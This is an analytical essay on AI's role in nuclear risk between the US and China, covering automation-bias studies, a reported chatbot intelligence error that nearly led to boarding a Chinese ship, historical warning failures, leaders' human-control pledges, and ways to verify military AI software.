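AI advice is dangerous only if someone acts on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied when people do so, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged its advice more accurately.

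Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original study who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis of mistakes covered only the easier questions, where a careful person could check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for differences between the groups.

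Wrong advice can mislead only people who were right to begin with. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, so they probably had more opportunities to be misled. This makes their lower error rate more impressive, but training may not explain it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and may have differed in other ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The number of trials they used nearly equals the number of easy questions that came with AI advice, so the 45 per cent probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI.

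Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the AI adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers see this as well-judged trust, but the label did not predict whether the advice in the experiment was right. Officers might likewise follow a poor system if their superiors vouched for it.

The experiment could not measure mistakes of omission, in which people overlook a danger because the machine raises no alarm. This is a serious gap for China, where technical writers have worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. Every participant also had only a few seconds, so the results don't show how much worse people would do with less time.

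### From a game to a PLA staff

PLA units have asked for systems that run DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, so the benchmarks test relevant model families. But a PLA staff would probably connect the model to its own documents, give it instructions in Chinese and perhaps train it further. The staff might also remove nuclear first use from the options. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own evaluation. Officers could also reject the system's answers, and their careers might depend on not recommending something their leaders had ruled out.

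The games are closest to the PLA's own work, since the Pentagon thinks the PLA is almost certainly trying to add AI to its wargames. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. In an open-ended game, a model may both play the enemy and decide the result of each move, so one mistaken assumption could make the enemy attack and make the attack succeed. Payne partly avoided this problem by using fixed rules to decide results, but the rules had their own bias towards escalation. Chinese planners who rehearsed with a similar game might conclude that Washington would answer every nuclear threat by escalating.

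In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect AI to worsen leaders' blind spots in a crisis, overload leaders with information and speed up escalation. The experiments support only part of this. They show that AI advice can change when a prompt is reworded, put in another language or repeated, and that people sometimes follow wrong advice they could have checked. None gave officers advice from a language model while varying how long they had to decide.

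Unstable advice is more dangerous when there is less time to check it. Staff with an afternoon can repeat a question, reword it and compare several models. A Chinese leader who waited for radar confirmation might have two or three minutes and see only one answer. When DeepSeek was asked each escalation question five times in identical form, it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42 per cent of the questions. A leader who saw only one of those answers would not know that the next might be the opposite.

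## Cases in which monitoring or warning went wrong

Nobody in the experiments had to act on a language model's answer in a real operation. According to CNN, American forces nearly acted on one in spring 2026, when they prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Three other errors help show how much of the problem is specific to AI: a Soviet false alarm in 1983, an inflated estimate of China's arsenal in 2011, and a misreading of DeepSeek's costs in early 2025.

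### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, disclosed an incident during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command was looking into the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East and gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

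According to the chatbot, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst accepted this and used AI again to write it up as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Its familiar format apparently made the contents look like ordinary intelligence, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.

Officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the operation was due to begin. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

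The analyst could probably have caught the mistake before sending the report by asking which piece of intelligence identified the cargo as nuclear components, and then reading it. In Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime recommends the older practice of checking information against several sources. That might not have been enough here, because the chatbot had drawn on both public information and intercepts, and a reader could have believed that both kinds of source supported the conclusion. A score that combines satellite and radar data can mislead an officer in the same way.

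People also check AI output less than they should. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

### Four anonymous sources

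The public evidence for the incident comes from people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's paragraphs. Four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

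Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four sources, which makes both details seem better supported than they are.

Officials neither confirmed nor denied the story when it appeared. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

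Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter does not independently confirm the episode. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), it cites only public reports and calls the episode a "potential" hallucination, the usual term for a falsehood that an AI model presents as fact. The senators may know more than they can say, because their committee posts give them access to secret information.

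CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear whether the intelligence about the manifest was ambiguous or the chatbot invented the nuclear connection. A clearer manifest might have prevented an error caused by ambiguity, but not an invented connection. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

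Some headlines went much further than the evidence. Engadget published Campbell (2026), *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, with a summary stating that the United States nearly attacked the ship. The plan was to intercept and board it. A boarding could have led to fighting, but the claim that the incident almost started a war is one anonymous person's judgement. Slashdot's word "fake" is also misleading, since nothing suggests that the analyst meant to deceive anyone.

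The incident matters for nuclear risk because a false report brought one nuclear-armed state close to using force against another's ship. It involved no nuclear weapon, warning system or launch procedure, and the word "nuclear" refers only to the supposed cargo.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' data.

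The warning computer classified the signals as launches, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. He later admitted that he had not been certain.

Ground radars detected no missiles, and none arrived. Investigators eventually traced the signals to sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space, but that night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for.

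A satellite watching from another angle could have exposed the mistake within minutes, but a second one in the same kind of orbit as the first might have repeated it. In 1984, the Soviet Union began adding warning satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator. Radar was a more independent check, but a slower one.

Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, was responsible for assessing the alarm and reporting it. He could not order a launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet procedures had required confirmation from several systems. Moscow has an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement is plausible. Even so, Soviet leaders would have received a report of an attack at a very bad moment, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

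The story became public only in the 1990s, and many of its details come from interviews with Petrov. Like the ship incident, it depends on the accounts of a few people, though here some of them gave their names.

### Tunnels and 3,000 warheads

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent about three years with his students studying the tunnels that China's missile force had dug. Chinese state media had described a network some 5,000 kilometres long. The team used satellite images, military publications, material from Chinese websites and a television drama about the missile force.

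Karber used this material to suggest that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated about 240 at the time. The Washington Post brought the study to wide attention in November 2011.

Other specialists objected within days. Hans Kristensen, who led the federation's count, argued that China had neither the nuclear material nor the launchers for so many weapons. Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, examined the sources for the high warhead figures and found unsourced internet posts. Karber replied that neither he nor anyone else outside China knew how many warheads it had. In 2012 General Robert Kehler, then the commander of American nuclear forces, also rejected the high estimates and put the arsenal at several hundred warheads.

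A short calculation before publication would have cast doubt on Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads. At three kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would need nine tonnes, about three times the military stock that the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated for 2023. Outside experts think China stopped producing plutonium for weapons around 1990, so the stock in 2011 was probably much the same. If Karber had assumed that the warheads used more uranium instead, he would have had to show where the uranium came from.

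Tunnel length is also a poor guide to what is inside. If 3,000 warheads were spread evenly through the network, they would be 1.7 kilometres apart. A country with few missiles has a particularly strong reason to build many hiding places, so long tunnels could indicate a small arsenal as easily as a large one.

The tunnels were real, and Karber had a point about how little outsiders could see. But China's later expansion doesn't show that his number was right. China has spent years building new silos and warheads, and the usual estimate is still only about 620 warheads.

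### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. The company calculated a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental rate of $2 an hour.

The number attracted much more attention in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of creating a rival to the best American models. Some concluded that American companies were wasting billions of dollars, or that export controls on chips had failed. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, a record one-day loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. R1's quality and low price also alarmed investors, so the misreading explains only part of the fall.

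The correction was in DeepSeek's own report, which stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts who pointed this out also made broader estimates, including one from SemiAnalysis that put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the published figure. That isn't the cost of V3 either, because a company uses its servers for many models and for serving customers.

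Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a more useful comparison. He wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but he was comparing the cost of training one model with the cost of training another. By his figure, V3 was several times cheaper to train rather than hundreds of times cheaper.

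Reading the sentence about excluded costs would have prevented the misunderstanding, and pricing the hardware would have helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, or 11 times the model's supposed cost of $5.6 million. Those who assumed that anyone with $5.6 million could do the same overlooked the need for a data centre to rent from, trained staff and the results of earlier experiments.

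Some headlines made a similar mistake in September 2025, after a paper in *Nature* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. They presented this as the cost of the whole model, although it covered only the training added to V3.

### Bad data, wrong inference and lack of time

| Case | Quality of the data | Wrong inference | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Unknown | Chatbot took the cargo for nuclear components | Unknown, but in wartime |
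| Soviet alarm | Misleading signals from sunlight | Computer took them for missiles | Minutes |
| Tunnels | Good on tunnels, poor on warheads | Karber took the tunnels as a sign of a huge arsenal | About three years |
| DeepSeek | Accurate, with a clear caveat | Commentators took one training run for the full cost | A month before the shares fell |

People drew wrong inferences in all four cases, including one in which the data were accurate, so better satellites or more intercepted signals would not have prevented every mistake. Time pressure only partly explains the mistakes, since Karber's team had years and DeepSeek's readers had weeks. It mainly affects how much harm a mistake does. Other experts could dispute the tunnel estimate for months without anyone being hurt, but a boarding or a missile launch can't be undone.

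AI could probably reduce errors like the one in 1983. Developers could train warning software to recognize sunlit clouds from recordings. But nobody had a recording of that alignment of sun, clouds and satellite before it caused an alarm, so software is likely to be weakest when a false signal appears for the first time. Petrov also used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, namely that an attack with only five missiles was unlikely. Programmers could add this as a rule, but an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

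AI might also help catch errors like Karber's. A language model can search thousands of Chinese pages for the oldest version of a claim, which would take a person days. Used carelessly, it would make the problem worse by counting 50 copies of one post as 50 sources. A model's summary of DeepSeek's report could also mislead readers if it left out the sentence about excluded costs.

The ship incident is the only one of the four in which AI made the original mistake, and the professional format AI gave the report made the mistake harder to notice. A separate program could have compared each statement in the report with the underlying intelligence and flagged any it didn't support. A check by the same chatbot would have been much less reliable, because it might have misread the cargo again.

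People can also blame AI too quickly. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in an American strike at Minab, in Iran. Critics had blamed AI for the deaths of more than 150 people in a strike on an Iranian school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign held humans responsible. The distinction affects the remedy, because replacing a chatbot would not correct outdated maps.

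All four errors were overstatements, which gave other people a reason to look again. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how often AI misses a real danger, the failure that has worried Chinese technical writers most. If the chatbot had missed real nuclear components in the manifest, no aircraft would have taken off, and probably nobody would have reread the report.

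## What Washington and Beijing have declared, and whether it can be checked

People made every decision that led to boarding the Chinese ship, so human control did not prevent the mistake. Yet human control is the main public promise that the American and Chinese governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons. Most of these promises appear in readouts, which are each government's own summaries of a meeting. A promise that both governments publish is better evidence of agreement than one that a single official recalls on television.

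### One sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) uses it to open an argument for going further. The sentence appeared in a passage about AI but does not itself mention AI. Neither side defined "control" or proposed a way to check it.

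The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but later writers often describe it more broadly. Shanahan, for example, describes an agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a launch, though execution comes after the decision.

The sentence also leaves out most of what happens before the decision. Suppose software detects an attack, selects the targets for a reply, recommends one of three options and routes the order to the missile crews. If Xi approves the recommendation after two minutes, a human has still made the decision. The sentence also doesn't specify when the human must decide. A leader could order in peacetime that a computer should launch if it detects nuclear explosions in China and loses contact with Beijing. Most people would call that a violation, but the wording leaves that unclear.

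These gaps may be deliberate, since a government that hopes to use AI to sort warning data faster has little reason to promise not to. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

The sentence was still a real step for Beijing. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Xi himself accepted a narrower version six months later.

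### American and Chinese positions on human control

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers communications and the launch itself. However, a later president can replace a posture review.

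Guerra argued in *Modernizing Arms Control* for writing human oversight into law. Congress adopted a weaker measure in December 2024, when the annual defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. The provision has no penalties and no list of forbidden uses. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

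In a 2021 paper on military AI, China called on states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. The paper warned of miscalculation but proposed no rule for nuclear command. According to AsiaOne, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, took much the same position at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it may suspect that some safety proposals are export controls in disguise.

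The two governments can use the same words to mean different things. In a 2018 paper, China described autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they operated without human intervention throughout their task and could not be stopped once started. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that description. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if someone could switch it off.

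China has not endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington launched in February 2023 and dozens of countries have joined. This reveals little about China's view of nuclear command, because Washington removed a clause on nuclear weapons before issuing the final text that November. Better evidence came in September 2024, when China declined, at a conference in Seoul, to endorse a document that called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Two months later it accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul document, but the sequence suggests that Beijing did not want a promise that also covered warning and communications.

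### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a plan for a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. The protocol would concern terrorists and criminals more than the two countries' armed forces.

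Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts their announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and expected the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

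Bessent wants the incident channel to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that officials have not publicly specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trade and finance officials don't command nuclear forces, so the planned memorandum between the armed forces could matter more in a military crisis.

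Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account does not mention nuclear weapons or military decisions in connection with AI. The next day, Bessent described an agreement on military AI in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

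Bessent described the arrangement in two ways. In one version, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the guns already on both navies' warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In the other version, AI could not act alone in "major military actions", and what this would prohibit depends on what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

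Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a separate three-way meeting. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but do not mention AI. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) says the meeting may prove to be a turning point or a photo opportunity that people soon forget. The promised dialogue would fill a gap left when China broke off nuclear risk talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, though the same dispute could end new talks.

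| Statement | What it promises | Links human control to nuclear use? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and incident channel | No | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, Xi's remarks | AI remains under human control | No | Chinese account |
| Shenzhen, three-way declaration | Dialogue on nuclear risks | No | Joint text |
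| Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Humans take part in major military actions | Only by implication | American official |

### What the expert dialogue proposed

More specific ideas have come from outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Two participants, Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, offered an American and a Chinese view in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026.

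Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that neither side could use the phrase to excuse a different level of autonomy.

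These rules would put nuclear systems off limits to a machine acting alone, but they would not stop a president or general from ordering an AI-enabled attack on those systems. The victim would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack, because malicious code in a warning centre carries no reliable record of who authorized it. An attacker could therefore order the intrusion and blame a malfunction.

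Jiang's third idea, a military hotline for AI incidents, addresses part of this problem. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could quickly call to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The caller might be lying, but the other country could compare the claim with its own evidence before retaliating.

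Existing hotlines have a poor record. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said in War on the Rocks that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A warning of nuclear attack leaves less than half an hour to respond. An AI hotline would therefore need officers with advance permission to answer and pass on basic facts. New equipment alone can't bring about that change in Chinese practice. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

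### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It never covered China. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus document. In a November 2026 paper, Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of treaties now that three large nuclear powers would have to agree.

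The centre thinks AI may be an easier place to start, because concern about the technology has already produced some cooperation. It plans to look for measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. It also addresses three common objections: that AI changes too fast, that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and that private companies control much of AI. On speed, it replies that armed forces take years to absorb a technology, so an agreement need not keep up with every new model. On companies, it replies that their testing standards are partly public, so they are easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret programme.

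The point about speed is more convincing for nuclear command than for the rest of the PLA, because nuclear forces have strong reasons to test new software slowly, while other units often give suppliers only three to six months. The point about public standards helps less, since China would probably not describe its warning-centre software by citing a commercial test, even if the software had started as a commercial product.

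The centre notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally renounced such machines. A treaty or joint legal text would be a firmer renunciation than the Lima readouts, and would also raise the question of how to check compliance.

### Counting missiles and checking software

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each hold up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count the covered objects on its front end to check the declared number of warheads. The two governments also exchanged lists of missiles and bases, told each other when missiles moved, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The last inspections took place in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

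Inspecting even a small random sample of missiles can deter cheating. Suppose a country declares one warhead on each of 100 missiles but secretly puts more on ten of them. If inspectors check 18 missiles at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The country would also need time to remove the extra warheads, and satellites might see the work.

A ban on software would be harder to check than a limit on warheads. A forbidden program might exist in a single command centre, and technicians could remove it before an inspection and reinstall it that evening. Detectors can also pick up the radiation from a warhead, but they cannot find a language model through the wall of a bunker. In 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists hold a detector near a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava*, and the instrument confirmed that a nuclear warhead was inside.

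Cryptography can help with the narrower task of checking whether a program has changed. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint. If inspectors had approved one version of a warning program, they could return a year later and check that the fingerprint was the same. They would still have to trust the machine that calculated it and know that no other computer was producing the actual warnings. They would also need to have understood the program before approving it, which is difficult if it is a machine-learning model, even when its developers cooperate.

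The host also has a good reason to refuse inspection, because an inspector who could examine China's warning software closely enough to confirm that it was safe might also learn how to deceive it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) makes the general argument that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the host becomes vulnerable. Inspectors can satisfy both conditions for missiles by counting objects under covers, but the conditions conflict much more sharply for nuclear command software.

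### Five ways to build confidence

Declarations are the easiest option, and their value depends on how specific they are. Almost no evidence could contradict a promise of "human control". But if China declared that officers assess satellite and radar warnings separately and that no program combines them into one score, a single technical paper or purchase notice might show that the claim was false. Foreign analysts would also know what to look for.

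Officers could go further and discuss procedures. Each side might explain who has to confirm an alarm, what happens when two sensors disagree, and whether advisers label AI-generated material. They would not have to reveal locations or codes. China might resist because a procedure can show an enemy how much time its leaders need, but even a partial answer about what happens when sensors disagree would be more useful than another general statement.

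Around New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at an air base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data, because both governments feared that a date error in their computers might cause a false alarm. The United States and China could hold a similar demonstration with recorded or simulated data, including a false signal, and let visitors see how officers responded. The host could prepare its best crew and use different software the next day, but the visitors would at least learn that the host had a procedure for false alarms and had practised it.

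Inspecting hardware works best where a safeguard is physical. An inspector could trace cables to see whether a warning computer is directly connected to launch equipment, or watch two people operate separate switches. This would provide some evidence against automatic launch, but none about the advice leaders receive. Looking for AI chips would be less useful, since one server can run a capable model and a screen in a bunker may be connected to computers hundreds of kilometres away. China would also be reluctant to show foreigners where its command centres are.

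Each government can also use its own intelligence services, which don't need the other's permission. An informant or an intercepted message might reveal a forbidden system that inspectors would never see. But a government that discovers a violation this way may keep quiet to protect its source, and if it does make an accusation, the other government can deny it. Intelligence works better for checking a specific declaration, because collectors know which fact they are trying to confirm.

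### What an uncheckable pledge is worth

Sceptics can make a strong case that signing a pledge is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Suppose 95 per cent of governments that intend to keep humans in control would sign, and so would 90 per cent of those that don't. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a government was sincere should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent after it signed. Sceptics can also cite the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, a treaty without inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway.

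A pledge could even do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses the ship incident to show how little a human in the loop may achieve. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024), published four days before the Lima meeting, warned that existing initiatives did not adequately address AI that advises people.

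The pledge can be useful even if it wouldn't stop a determined cheat, because officials who are trying to follow orders make most decisions about military software. A Chinese officer who opposes automatic launch can cite Xi's words, and an engineer might include a step for human approval because of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A leader with two minutes to decide would get more help from a rule that officers must see each sensor's result separately than from a general commitment to human control.

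Some unverified agreements have worked well. In 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, including signals and regular meetings to discuss violations. No inspectors were necessary because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. An agreement about AI incidents could work similarly when both sides can see the effects, such as when a drone strays or software breaks into a foreign network. It would work less well for a program inside a command bunker, because the other side may not see its mistakes until someone acts on them.
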